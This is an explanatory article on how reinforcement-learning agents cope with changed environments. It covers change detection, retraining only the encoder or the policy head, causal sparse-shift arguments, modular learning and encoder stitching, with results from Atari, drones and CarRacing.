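Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the gap with a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time. With enough practice it can read the maps of all the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it would misread more than 5 per cent of new maps, looking through the windows is the better policy for new zoos. The policy it learned is then optimal for the training zoos but not for the larger model that also includes the new ones.

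In some of the Atari games, the change is visible on the screen. The ball's new colour appears at least as a different shade of grey, and a few frames can show that the opponent's paddle has stopped moving. But ordinary training gave the agents no reason to use this information.

Using time as the hidden variable creates another problem, because Q-learning requires the agent to visit every state repeatedly and no agent can visit the same moment twice. Chandak and colleagues make a similar point about health care, where nobody can return to an earlier year to try a different treatment. They therefore assume that the way the world changes is fixed, so that past changes help to predict future ones. Without some assumption of this kind, past experience may be no use for predicting how well a policy will do later.

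### Testing whether the world has changed

Li, Shi and colleagues developed a statistical test to check whether the optimal action values stayed the same throughout a set of recorded data. For each of many possible change times, the test estimates the values separately from the data before and after that time and measures the difference. It then uses random resampling to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The test can detect both sudden and gradual changes.

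The researchers chose the optimal values because these determine the best policy. The optimal values don't depend on which policy collected the data. The test can still detect a harmless change. For example, doubling every reward would change the optimal values but not the best actions.

The researchers applied the test to a 2018 study in which US medical interns received activity tips on their phones and might have responded less as they got used to the messages. In some medical specialties, policies learned only from the data since the last detected change were estimated to add 100 steps per person per day.

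Other methods look for changes while the agent is learning. Bui and colleagues' program estimates how likely each observed transition is, given recent experience, and makes the agent explore more when transitions become unlikely. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) instead sets aside occasional episodes in which the agent tries selected actions in selected states, and tests separately for changes in the rewards and in the states that follow. Its performance is close to the theoretical best for sudden changes if the changes are far enough apart and the agent can reach the states it needs to test.

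All these methods need some experience of the new world, so they can't prevent the first failures. Most of the theory behind them also assumes that the agent knows the true state. If an agent treated screen images as states, a recoloured game could look like a new set of transitions even though its rules were the same. When DARLING detects a change, it resets the learner completely, even if only one reward has changed.

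## When could retraining one module be enough?

A new encoder can fully restore an agent's play, with no change to the policy head, if only the image has changed and the new image still contains all the information the old encoder used. In practice, the new encoder has to be learned from limited experience, and the original network may not separate perception from action selection in the way this repair requires.

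### A new encoder for an old policy head

Let f be the encoder and h the policy head. When the agent receives an image o (in Atari games, a stack of four frames), it acts according to h(f(o)). Suppose a change T alters the images but not the game, so the agent receives T(o) instead of o. Without retraining, the agent computes h(f(T(o))), and its head receives features that may not have occurred in training.

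Now suppose there is a new encoder f′ with

f′(T(o)) = f(o)

for every image o that the original game can produce. Then h(f′(T(o))) = h(f(o)), so the agent takes each action with the same probability as before the change. The rules are also the same, so the next situation has the same distribution as before, and so does the one after that. The expected return is therefore the same too.

An encoder can give only one answer for each image. If T turns two images o₁ and o₂ into the same image, f′ cannot return both f(o₁) and f(o₂) unless they are equal. Nothing else stands in the way, so f′ exists exactly when

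T(o₁) = T(o₂) implies f(o₁) = f(o₂).

The pixel change T may merge images to which the old encoder gave the same features, but not images to which it gave different ones. T can therefore erase information that the old encoder ignored, such as the score display if the encoder never used it. If T is reversible, the new encoder f′ always exists, because it can undo the change and then apply the old encoder.

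An imperfect match can be enough. If the new encoder shifts each of a DQN agent's action values by at most e, the agent still picks the same action whenever the best value exceeds the next by more than 2e. For example, if the top two values are 5.0 and 4.7, shifts below 0.15 don't change the action.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, prove a version of this result for a two-layer network. The network computes v·φ(Bx), where x is the image, B and v are the weights of the first and last layers, and φ sets negative numbers to zero. If a change multiplies the image by an invertible matrix A, new first-layer weights BA⁻¹ cancel it exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Retraining only the last layer may fail, because the old first layer can discard information the last layer needs. They treat blurring as an invertible change. Pixelation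 is not invertible, because it replaces each block of pixels with a single value, so different images can become identical.

### When the old play cannot or should not come back

If the ball's new colour is exactly as bright as the background, the usual conversion to greyscale makes the ball vanish before the image reaches the encoder. Frames that differ only in the ball's position become identical, so no f′ can separate them. Giving the agent colour images would solve the problem, but that requires changing the image preprocessing as well as the encoder.

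Losing information can also change which policy is best. Fog doesn't change the road or the car, but a driver who can see less should slow down. A policy head that learned to drive in clear weather may go too fast even with the best possible encoder for fog. In Pong with an invisible ball, an agent retrained as a whole might do fairly well by following the opponent's paddle, but an old head that relied on the ball would not do this.

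The Pong shortcut is a different problem. An opponent that stands still doesn't change how the game draws the screen, so the old encoder already meets the condition perfectly. But meeting the condition only guarantees that the agent keeps its old behaviour, which is what needs fixing here.

Retraining the encoder might still raise the score by changing what a feature represents. If the head uses one feature as the height of the opponent's paddle, an encoder trained on reward could learn to put the ball's height there instead. More generally, if each action has some set of features that leads the head to pick it, a powerful enough encoder could produce the features for the right action, so a frozen head rarely makes good play impossible.

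But such an encoder has learned part of how to play the game, and learning that may take as much experience as learning a new policy. So if an agent recovers when only its encoder is retrained, that does not prove the encoder was at fault. The evidence would be more convincing if the new encoder's features also matched the old ones in corresponding situations.

### Do real changes affect only one part?

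The case for modular agents depends partly on what kinds of change occur. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe a system as a set of causal mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ)

The "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis holds that a small change in a distribution usually affects only some of the mechanisms that produce it. The hypothesis is derived from the assumptions that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged and that knowing one gives no information about another.

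The hypothesis applies only if the factors follow the direction of cause and effect. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so the two countries can differ in how many stations are high up while sharing the same relationship between altitude and temperature.

Suppose a high station is cold with probability 80 per cent and a low one with probability 20 per cent in both countries, but half of the stations are high in the first country and a fifth in the second. A model that starts from altitude and predicts temperature needs only the share of high stations changed between countries. A model that starts from temperature and predicts altitude needs changes throughout, because the share of cold stations falls from 50 to 32 per cent and the chance that a cold station is high falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

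For an agent, the separate mechanisms include how the game draws the screen, how objects move and what earns points. The red paddle and ball in Breakout change only the first. But an encoder runs against the direction of cause and effect, since it infers the state from the image:

p(s|o) ∝ p(o|s) p(s)

If each image could come from only one state, how common each state is makes no difference to the encoder's best guess. But if a faint smudge could be either the ball or noise, the best guess depends on how often the ball appears there. A new layout can change that frequency, so it could require a new encoder even if the game draws every object as before. Changing one mechanism may therefore require changing more than one module.

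It is also unclear how often the hypothesis holds. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) notes that learning is impossible without some restriction on how the world can change. Its method recovers the causal structure with high probability if changes are sparse, but this does not show that they usually are. The altered Atari games don't show this either, because researchers chose to edit one thing at a time. Outside such tests, several things can change together, as when winter affects both what a self-driving car's camera records and how its tyres grip the road.

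### Fewer changes do not always mean faster learning

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls sparse change one of the main arguments for the efficiency of causal models, since only part of such a model needs adapting. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) tests whether this makes learning faster. It compares two models of a pair of variables, each with K possible values, after a change to one variable. The causal model treats one variable as the cause of the other, and the anticausal model reverses this.

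In one case, the effect changed in a way that no longer depended on the cause. The causal model then had to change K parameters and the anticausal model K² + K, which is 20 against 420 when K, the number of values, is 20. Even so, the causal model did not learn significantly faster. Both models started at a similar total distance from their new best settings, and many small adjustments can take no longer than a few large ones.

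The causal model did adapt fastest on average in another set of tests, which mixed changes to the cause with changes to the effect. So the right structure can help, but the number of parameters that have to change does not reliably predict how much.

### AdaRL adjusts a few numbers

*AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies the sparse-change idea to reinforcement learning. AdaRL first gathers experience from several versions of a game and learns a model of them. The model has hidden states that all versions share, and a few numbers, called change factors, that differ between versions. Separate factors cover the picture, the movement of objects and the reward. AdaRL also learns which states and factors influence one another, so it can leave out those that never affect future reward.

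AdaRL then uses deep Q-learning to train one policy across all the versions, with the relevant change factors as part of its input. In a new version, it estimates the factors from a small sample and keeps everything else fixed, including the policy.

Huang and colleagues prove that the policy never needs the factors that affect only the picture. This agrees with the encoder argument that a new colour does not change the best action once the model has inferred the state correctly. The model still needs the picture factors to infer the state.

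The table shows scores in modified versions of Pong, averaged over 30 trials. Each change was outside the range covered in training, and AdaRL had 50 samples from the new version. The fixed agent learned from all the training versions together but did not adapt. The last column shows scores for an agent trained fully on the new version.

| Change | Fixed agent | AdaRL | Trained on the new version |
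|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8.3 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Image size | 6.6 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Noise | 6.0 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Rotation | 6.4 | 15.8 | 19.9 |

A version of AdaRL that assumed everything could influence everything else scored 17.9 with new colours but only 12.8 with new image sizes and 12.7 with new rotations. Learning the structure therefore helped, though the difference for new colours was not statistically significant.

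AdaRL is good evidence that an agent can adapt from few samples when its model already includes the kind of factor that may change. It was trained on Pong in three colours before it adapted to a fourth. An agent trained only on ordinary Breakout has no colour factor to adjust, and fifty samples are too few to identify which of its 1.7 million weights to change.

As with the recoloured ball, how researchers classify the rotation depends on how they define the state. Huang and colleagues count the rotation as a change in how objects move, but if the state records positions within the game instead of on the screen, the rotation changes only the image.

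### Where does the encoder end?

Where to draw the boundary between encoder and head is also a choice. The table divides the standard Atari network for a game with four actions, such as Breakout. The last column gives the number of multiplications needed to process one input.

| Part | Parameters | Share of parameters | Share of multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers | 77,984 | 4.6% | 83% |
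| Fully connected layer | 1,606,144 | 95.3% | 17% |
| Output layer | 2,052 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Whole network | 1,686,180 | 100% | 100% |

Retraining only the encoder changes less than 5 per cent of the network's parameters if the encoder ends after the convolutional layers. If it also includes the fully connected layer, which turns the image into 512 features, it holds 99.9 per cent of the parameters, so retraining it is almost the same as retraining the whole network.

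An earlier boundary leaves fewer parameters to change but makes a repair harder. With those fewer parameters, the new encoder has to reproduce all 3,136 outputs of the convolutional layers instead of the 512 features, including details that the next layer might have ignored.

Mirroring the screen, for example, loses no information, so the function f′ exists. But each of the 49 positions in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of only 36 × 36 pixels in the 84 × 84 image. The positions on the left edge receive nothing from the right side of the screen, where the objects they used to respond to now appear. Retraining the convolutional layers cannot fix that. If the fully connected layer can change too, mirroring every filter and rearranging that layer's weights to match solves the problem exactly. A new colour is easier to correct with the convolutional layers alone, because they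 apply the same correction across the whole image.

Other designs distribute the parameters differently. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) report in *Impoola* that the larger IMPALA network has 626,256 parameters for a 64 × 64 image, 84 per cent of them in the layer after the convolutions. They discovered this layer's importance by accident when a programming mistake removed nearly all of its weights and the agent still played well. Their own design averages each feature over the whole image before passing it on. In a network with twice the usual number of filters, this reduced the layer's share of the parameters from 73 to 4 per cent and the total from 1.44 million to 0.41 million.

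Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the same kind of averaging improved the scores of both the IMPALA network and the standard Atari network. In the standard network, it would cut the number of weights feeding the fully connected layer by a factor of 49, from 7 × 7 × 64 × 512 to 64 × 512. The convolutional layers would then hold about 69 per cent of all parameters. The same layers would still handle seeing and acting, so such percentages are a poor guide to how large a repair is.

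### What retraining costs

Freezing the later layers and retraining only the convolutional ones saves some computation and memory, but not very much, even though only 4.6 per cent of the parameters change. The convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic, and every image still has to pass through the whole network. The error signal also has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the convolutional ones.

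Gathering new experience can be a much larger burden. Playing 200 million Atari frames at the console's normal speed of 60 per second takes about 39 days. A simulator can run faster and in many copies, but a robot in a factory cannot. For the robot, the important measures are how many new situations it must go through and how many mistakes it makes on the way.

Whether retraining one module is enough depends on what the agent can learn from the new experience. If someone can show the agent the same situations before and after the change, each pair gives a target for all 512 features. Without such pairs, the agent has to learn from reward, and an agent that misses nearly every ball gets little reward, however few parameters it has to change.

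There is a theoretical reason to think that keeping old knowledge can reduce how much new experience an agent needs. *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics* (Liu, Misra and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that roughly knows how its world works but not how to interpret its observations, like a robot with a building's floor plan and an unfamiliar camera. The amount of experience required by the paper's algorithm grows polynomially with the length of the task and does not depend on the number of states. No algorithm can achieve this without some prior knowledge. The result requires the observations to identify the state, much as f′ requires T to preserve all the information the encoder used.

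Lee and colleagues tested partial retraining on image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures instead of rewards. They divided each network into three or four blocks and a last layer, retrained one part at a time on a small set of changed images, and compared the best result with that of retraining the whole network.

| Change | No retraining | Best single part | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
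| Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | 52.6% | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| New subtypes of familiar classes (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Labels swapped (CIFAR-Flip) | 0% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Misleading cue no longer works (CelebA) | 27.8% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Retraining the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes, and the last layer for swapped labels and misleading cues. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the classifier had to recognise hair colour but had learned to rely on gender. The Pong shortcut is more like this case than like a corrupted image.

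Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage of retraining only part of a network to the small amount of new data. Retraining the whole network can fit the few new examples too closely and destroy useful knowledge, and freezing most of the network prevents this. For corrupted images, the advantage shrank as the amount of data grew. This finding supports retraining one module when new experience is scarce, but an agent that can collect millions of frames may gain little from it.

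Retraining the wrong part can leave accuracy low. In another test, the researchers damaged one block of a classifier by adding noise to its weights. When they damaged the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5 per cent, while retraining only the last layer reached 33.7 per cent. Retraining everything reached 87.8 per cent, which makes it a safer choice when nobody knows where the fault is.

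Retraining each part in turn would find the right one, but every trial takes another round of training. Lee and colleagues also tried an automatic method that gives larger updates to weights whose gradients are large relative to their size. It matched or beat full retraining on all seven of their main tests, though it usually did worse than retraining only the best part.

### Can one part learn without disturbing the others?

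Freezing the rest of a network forces a repair to stay local, but it would be more convenient if the learning algorithm left sound parts alone without being told which they were. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is possible. Each of their modules handles one action and calculates that action's value or the score that determines its probability, so the modules don't correspond to an encoder and a head.

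They set two requirements. First, the modules must start out independent, which rules out shared weights. Second, the learning signals must be independent given what happened in the episode and what the modules were before the update, so that one module's signal gives no further information about another's. Otherwise the updates will make modules that started out independent depend on each other.

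It is generally impossible to compute whether two signals are independent in this sense. Chang and colleagues instead draw the learning algorithm as a graph of causes and effects and look for a hidden quantity that feeds into more than one signal. This lets researchers check an algorithm before training anything.

All policy-gradient methods, including PPO, fail the test. They turn the actions' scores into probabilities that must add up to 1, so every update involves all the actions. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent tries the first, which turns out well. The basic update raises the first score in proportion to 0.4 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.3 and 0.1, even though the agent tried neither of them.

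Value methods that learn from one step at a time can pass. In Q-learning, the signal for the chosen action is the gap between its current value and its target, and the other actions receive no signal. Methods that add up rewards over several steps fail, because the same sum enters several signals. Even one-step methods pass only if the sequence of decisions has no cycles. If an episode reaches the same state from two different states, both updates use the same estimate of what comes next.

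DQN also fails, but because its actions share nearly all their weights. So none of the three main algorithms behind the Atari results (DQN, PPO and IMPALA) meets both requirements. An engineer can still freeze part of such an agent, but ordinary training will not keep the changes local. Tabular Q-learning does meet both requirements, and so would a version of DQN with a separate network for each action.

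### Opening the right door

Chang and colleagues tested their idea on tasks much simpler than an Atari game. In one, the agent passes through three rooms by choosing the door that matches the key in each. It receives a reward of 1 if it opens all the right doors and nothing otherwise. The state is a list of ten zeros and ones that identifies the room and the key, so the agent has no images to interpret.

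They compared three algorithms. The cloned Vickrey society (CVS) meets both requirements. Each action has its own network, which makes a bid, and the agent takes the action with the highest bid. The winning network pays the second-highest bid and receives the reward plus the highest bid in the next state, which pushes each network's bid toward the action's true value. Ordinary PPO meets neither requirement. The third, PPOF, is a version of PPO with a separate network for each action, so it meets only the first requirement.

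The agents learned to open doors A, B and C in order. The researchers then changed one decision, such as making D the last door instead of C, and let training continue. They tried nine such changes across three kinds of task, with ten training runs for each algorithm. CVS adapted fastest in all nine. Its advantage was largest when the last of three decisions changed. In that case, PPO needed 13.9 times as much experience as CVS, and PPOF needed 6.1 times as much.

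PPOF did badly there because it unlearned the first two decisions, which were still correct, and then had to relearn them. This fits the theory that modules need independent learning signals as well as independent networks. But CVS also differs from PPOF in that it learns values and chooses actions by auction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning signals. CVS also took about twice as long to process the same amount of experience, so its advantage would be roughly half as large if measured in computing time.

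A second experiment tested forgetting by having the agents learn one task, then another that used different actions, and then return to the first. CVS relearned the first task with less than a tenth of the experience PPO needed, but PPOF did just as well, so separate networks alone were enough to protect the old skill. Chang and colleagues say they cannot yet explain when independent signals matter and when separate networks are enough.

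These results are encouraging for changes that fall within one module, which is the kind the researchers designed the tasks to test. A change in what the agent sees, such as the ball turning red, would be a much worse case for this design. Each action's network would process the screen in its own way, so the new colour could affect all of them at once.

### Do modules learn separate jobs?

The modules in a network may not each do a different job. To study this, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie trained about 20,000 models for *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). They generated data from 2 to 32 rules and gave each modular network one module per rule. In the simplest tasks, each rule combined two inputs in a different way, and the network received a label identifying which rule applied. Ideally, each module would learn one rule.

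They compared four designs. The first was a monolithic network. In the second, the modules learned how much each should contribute to the answer. The third chose between modules using only the rule label, and the fourth assigned one module to each rule from the start.

The last design performed best in most comparisons, both on familiar data and on data from a changed distribution, so a correct division of labour is useful. But the networks that had to learn their own division did not learn this one. Some modules handled several rules while others did almost nothing, and the problem got worse as the number of rules grew. Letting the network choose modules using only the rule label helped slightly. Ordinary modular networks usually beat monolithic ones, though often only by a small margin.

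Mittal and colleagues used artificial tasks. They also trained all the models with the same generic settings, so better-tuned training might have divided the rules among the modules better. They did not test what happens when one rule changes. Still, repairing one module would be difficult in a network where several modules share a rule or one module handles many rules.

Theoretical work supports this. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies how simple linear modules learn and concludes that a design can guarantee that modules combine, but not that each one specialises.

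Good performance doesn't prove that modules have specialised either. Networks with several "experts", parallel modules whose outputs the network combines, have improved scores in Atari games. Sokar and Castro describe earlier work showing that one expert does nearly as well as several, and that most of the gain comes from how the network divides up the image features before the experts receive them.

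Modules sometimes specialise without special measures to make them do so. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) trained one controller with five experts to handle many physical systems, using a single overall training signal. One expert received 98 per cent of the weight for a Boeing 747 and 95 per cent for the Crazyflie, a small drone, while another received the largest share for two quite different systems. The experts had clearly divided the work, but some served more than one system, so retraining the first expert to suit a change in the 747 could also affect how the controller flies the drone.

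Researchers can encourage a clearer division between modules. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which two modules specialised when they had few connections between them. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training method in which groups of neurons compete for each input. The groups came to respond to different classes of image, with almost no loss of accuracy. Forcing the strongest connections to stay within each group had lowered accuracy without giving the groups meaningful roles. However, the competing groups specialised by class of image, which is different from separating seeing from acting.

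An encoder and a policy head can't duplicate each other's work as easily as parallel experts can, because the head's only input is the encoder's output. But training doesn't force each feature to have a particular meaning. If we reorder the 512 features and rearrange the head's weights to match, the agent plays exactly as before. Two equally good agents can therefore have encoders that don't work with each other's heads. A replacement encoder has to produce the features its head learned to use, so it must either copy the old encoder's output or train with the frozen head attached.

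## What happens when only the vision module is replaced or retrained?

In the most favourable tests, an agent with a new vision module does almost as well as one trained as a whole. A simulated racing drone passed every gate over mud and snow after its designers retrained only its perception network. Simulated cars lost 4 to 7 per cent of their usual score when their policy heads received features from encoders trained on a different colour of grass. But similar swaps often failed in Atari games, and some agents play badly in altered games even when they receive the correct position of every object.

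### Modules trained to fit together

In an early demonstration, Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016) split the network controlling each simulated robot arm into two modules (*Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*). A task module processed the camera image, and a robot module combined its output with the arm's joint angles and speeds to produce motor commands. Three arms learned to reach for blocks of four colours. Arms reaching for the same colour shared a task module, and each arm used the same robot module for every colour.

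The researchers left one of the twelve combinations out of training, an arm with four links reaching for the black block, and then joined the two relevant modules without further training. In four test positions, the tip of the arm ended 0.08 to 0.28 units from the block. With the task module for another colour, it ended 1.65 to 2.41 units away, farther than with a random network (1.16 to 1.35). A similar test with pushing a block also worked. A test with pulling a drawer failed, but with more training the combined modules learned the task faster than a new network, even when the new network earned extra reward for moving towards the drawer.

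These modules worked together because each had been trained jointly with several others. Devin and colleagues also kept the connection between modules narrow and randomly switched off some of its features during training. Otherwise, a robot module could have developed separate inputs for each task. An agent trained alone on ordinary Breakout has not been trained in this way.

Müller, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Controller Fusion Network by Online Trajectory Filtering*, came closer to repairing only the vision module. Their drone's perception network takes a camera image and predicts five points along the centre of the track ahead. A control network turns these points, together with the drone's orientation and velocity, into flight commands. To handle new ground textures, the researchers retrained only the perception network. The table shows averages over seven test tracks.

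| Surroundings | Perception retrained | Gates passed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grass | – | 100% | 66.9 |
| Mud | Yes | 100% | 67.5 |
| Snow | Yes | 100% | 68.3 |
| Sharper grass texture | No | 100% | 69.8 |
| Rain | No | 100% | 68.7 |
| Sunrise | No | 99.3% | 73.8 |
| Night | No | 96.3% | 86.0 |
| Fog | No | 95.5% | 85.5 |

The drone flew almost as fast over mud and snow as over the original grass, so the old control network works with a new perception network. But Müller and colleagues gave no scores for mud and snow without retraining, or for a fully retrained drone. We therefore can't tell how much damage the retraining repaired, though the results for rain and sharper grass suggest it may have been little.

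The drone also had an advantage over Atari agents because its five points mean the same thing whichever network predicts them, and the simulator supplies their true positions. A new perception network can therefore learn from labelled examples. Nobody can write down the correct 512 features for a Breakout frame with a red ball. A designer could give an Atari agent a similar interface, but would have to decide in advance what information the policy head needs.

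### Turning the new picture back into the old one

In 2019, Gamrian and Goldberg changed the agent's input and left the whole agent alone. They trained agents on ordinary Breakout, then altered the game's appearance, for example by adding lines to the background. The agents failed completely. Fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights, took longer than training a new agent from scratch.

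Gamrian and Goldberg then used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn frames from the altered game into frames that looked like the ordinary one. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. The old agent played from the translated frames. This approach needed much less experience than fine-tuning, and they could improve the policy further by imitation learning.

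If G is the translator, the repaired agent computes h(f(G(T(o)))). The translator and the old encoder together act as a new encoder, and the policy head still receives features like those it trained on. Training G requires only a collection of frames from each version of the game, with no rewards or matched pairs of frames.

The weakness is that a translated frame can look realistic but be inaccurate. A Breakout frame with the ball in the wrong place still looks normal, so the network that evaluates the images may not detect the error. Collecting the frames could also be a problem, because an agent that keeps missing the ball never reaches the later stages of the game.

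### Adapting the encoder without reward

A deployed robot often gets no reward signal, but its actions can still be recorded. In 2021, Hansen and colleagues used those actions to keep training the encoder after deployment. During ordinary training, the encoder served both the policy head and a second head that predicted, from the images before and after a step, which action the agent had taken. After deployment, the encoder kept training on this prediction task while the policy head stayed fixed. This improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments.

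The prediction task may not preserve everything the policy head needs. In Breakout, the paddle's movement is enough to show which way the agent moved the joystick, so this training could help an encoder find a red paddle without helping it find a red ball.

*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that retrains the encoder until its features have the same overall distribution as before the change. It doesn't need matched images either, but the right distribution does not guarantee the right features for each image. If the ball is on the left of the screen as often as on the right, an encoder that swapped left and right would produce the same distribution, and the paddle would go the wrong way every time. Both methods also deal only with changes in appearance, as Ricciardi and colleagues point out.

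### Why a separately trained encoder doesn't fit

Another way to get a new encoder is to train a second agent in the changed game and attach its encoder to the first agent's policy head. Ricciardi and colleagues found that this fails even when the game hasn't changed. They trained several PPO agents on the same version of Breakout, with different random starting weights. The intact agents averaged 298 points, but agents that combined one agent's encoder with another's head averaged 8. In Pong, the same swap reduced the score from 21 to −21, the worst possible result.

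Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, explains this as a difference in coordinates. Two networks that learn the same task from the same data must make similar distinctions, but their starting weights and the course of training affect which numbers represent those distinctions.

Suppose a Pong agent's encoder outputs the ball's height as feature 1 and the paddle's height as feature 2, and its head moves the paddle up when feature 1 is larger and down when feature 2 is larger. A second agent's encoder has learned the same two features in the opposite order. With the second agent's encoder, the first agent's head would move the paddle down whenever it should go up. Real encoders have hundreds or thousands of features, which can also differ in scale and mix several quantities together.

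### Comparing each image with reference images

Relative representations avoid this problem by describing an image through its similarity to other images. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that this allows parts of independently trained networks to work together, including networks for text, images and audio. Ricciardi and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning:

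1. Choose a set of reference images, called anchors, and collect images of the same situations in each version of the game.
2. Pass the anchors for the current version through its encoder.
3. Pass the current image through the same encoder and calculate how similar its features are to those of each anchor.
4. Give the policy head this list of similarities instead of the features themselves.

With anchors a₁ to a_k, the head receives

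z = [cos(f(o), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(o), f(a_k))],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For example, suppose one encoder turns an image into (3, 4) and two anchors into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The image's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second encoder uses coordinates that are rotated by 90 degrees and twice as large, so it turns the image into (−8, 6) and the anchors into (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8. The method can't help if the encoders have learned different things, for instance if one of them ignores the ball.

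The encoder changes throughout training, which changes the anchors' features. To keep the policy head's input steady, Ricciardi and colleagues use a running average of those features, keeping 99.9 per cent of the old average at each update. Maiorca calculates that the average has a memory of about 1,000 updates.

The head has to learn from similarities from the start, so this method can't repair an ordinary agent that has already finished training. A follow-up, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, removes this restriction. It takes two ordinary agents and uses the anchors to fit a map

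τ(x) = Rx + b

from one encoder's features x to the other's, where R is a matrix and b a constant shift. The combined agent then acts according to h(τ(f(o))), with no further training of the encoder f or the head h.

### Swaps on the racetrack

Ricciardi and colleagues tested both methods on CarRacing, a simple driving game seen from above. They trained agents on green, red and blue grass, and on green grass with a more distant camera. The encoder here is only the convolutional layers, and the head is everything after them. In the table, the car drives in the surroundings its encoder was trained for. Agents trained as a whole scored 829 on green, 854 on red, 852 on blue and 872 with the distant camera.

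| Encoder from | Head from | Direct swap | Relative representations | Fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green, another agent | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Green | Red | 167 | 787 | 786 |
| Green | Blue | −4 | 794 | 829 |
| Red | Green | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Red | Blue | 22 | 803 | 809 |
| Blue | Green | 137 | 791 | 839 |
| Blue | Red | 130 | 793 | 808 |
| Distant camera | Green | 152 | 527 | 714 |

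With relative representations, swaps between colours lowered the score by 4 to 7 per cent. With the fitted map, the change ranged from a 5 per cent loss to a 1 per cent gain. These differences could be due to chance, since the standard deviations are around 40 to 80 points. Swaps between colours worked about as well as swaps between two agents trained on green, so most of the difficulty came from the separate training runs, not the new colour.

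The distant camera was harder. The car lost 40 per cent with relative representations and 18 per cent with the fitted map. Changing the zoom moves almost everything in the image, and a simple map between features may not fully correct for that.

These scores are good, but each encoder came from an agent that had trained fully on its own colour, for 5 million steps or about three hours. That agent could already drive on that colour with its own policy head, so someone who only wants a car that can drive on red grass has no reason to move the encoder to another agent.

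The method saves time when there are many combinations of appearance and task. Ricciardi and colleagues had four appearances and four driving tasks, such as driving slowly or using a different set of controls. Training a separate agent for each of the 16 combinations would take 52 hours. Four agents can provide an encoder for every appearance and a head for every task, and take only 13 hours to train. Maiorca puts the saving at 39 hours; the figure in the original paper's text is 88, which doesn't match its table. But some of the combined agents perform worse than agents trained as a whole. With heads trained for slow driving, agents using the fitted map scored 746 to 824 across the three colours, compared with 996 for an agent trained as a whole on green.

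Training on several colours at once was not an adequate substitute in this game. An agent trained on green, red and yellow grass scored only 158 on blue.

### Where do the matching images come from?

Both methods need pairs of images that show the same situation before and after the change. Ricciardi and colleagues obtained them by repeating the same actions with the same random numbers in two versions of the game, or by recolouring stored frames. A robot outdoors can't repeat a drive exactly in different weather. If engineers know a colour change well enough to recolour old frames, they can often reverse it before the image reaches the agent, so they don't need a new encoder.

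Work on robots and cars uses similar pairs. *Perception Stitching* (2024) records an expert's movements with one camera arrangement and replays them with another. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) connects an updated perception encoder to an old self-driving network by training only a small layer between them and freezing the rest. The layer can learn from paired features or from the driving task itself, with an optional penalty for features that differ from the old ones.

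*UniLatent* (2026) trains the encoder to match directly. It freezes one encoder, E_T, and trains another, E_S, on paired images o_S and o_T to minimise

‖E_S(o_S) − E_T(o_T)‖².

If this reached zero on every possible pair, it would meet the condition for an exact repair. But *UniLatent* trains its policy only after matching the encoders, so it prepares a robot for a known difference between training and use rather than repairing an existing policy head.

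### Atari games leave less room for error

Relative representations did much worse in Atari games than on the racetrack. Ricciardi and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Boxing and Breakout with plain, green and red backgrounds, and tested all nine combinations of encoder and head in each game. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores.

| Game | Ordinary agent, intact | Relative agent, intact | Ordinary agents, direct swap | Relative agents, swap |
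|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 to 21 | −21 to −20 | −7 to 8 |
| Boxing | 95 to 96 | 88 to 95 | −38 to −18 | 11 to 66 |
| Breakout | 132 to 298 | 77 to 146 | 7 to 15 | 14 to 71 |

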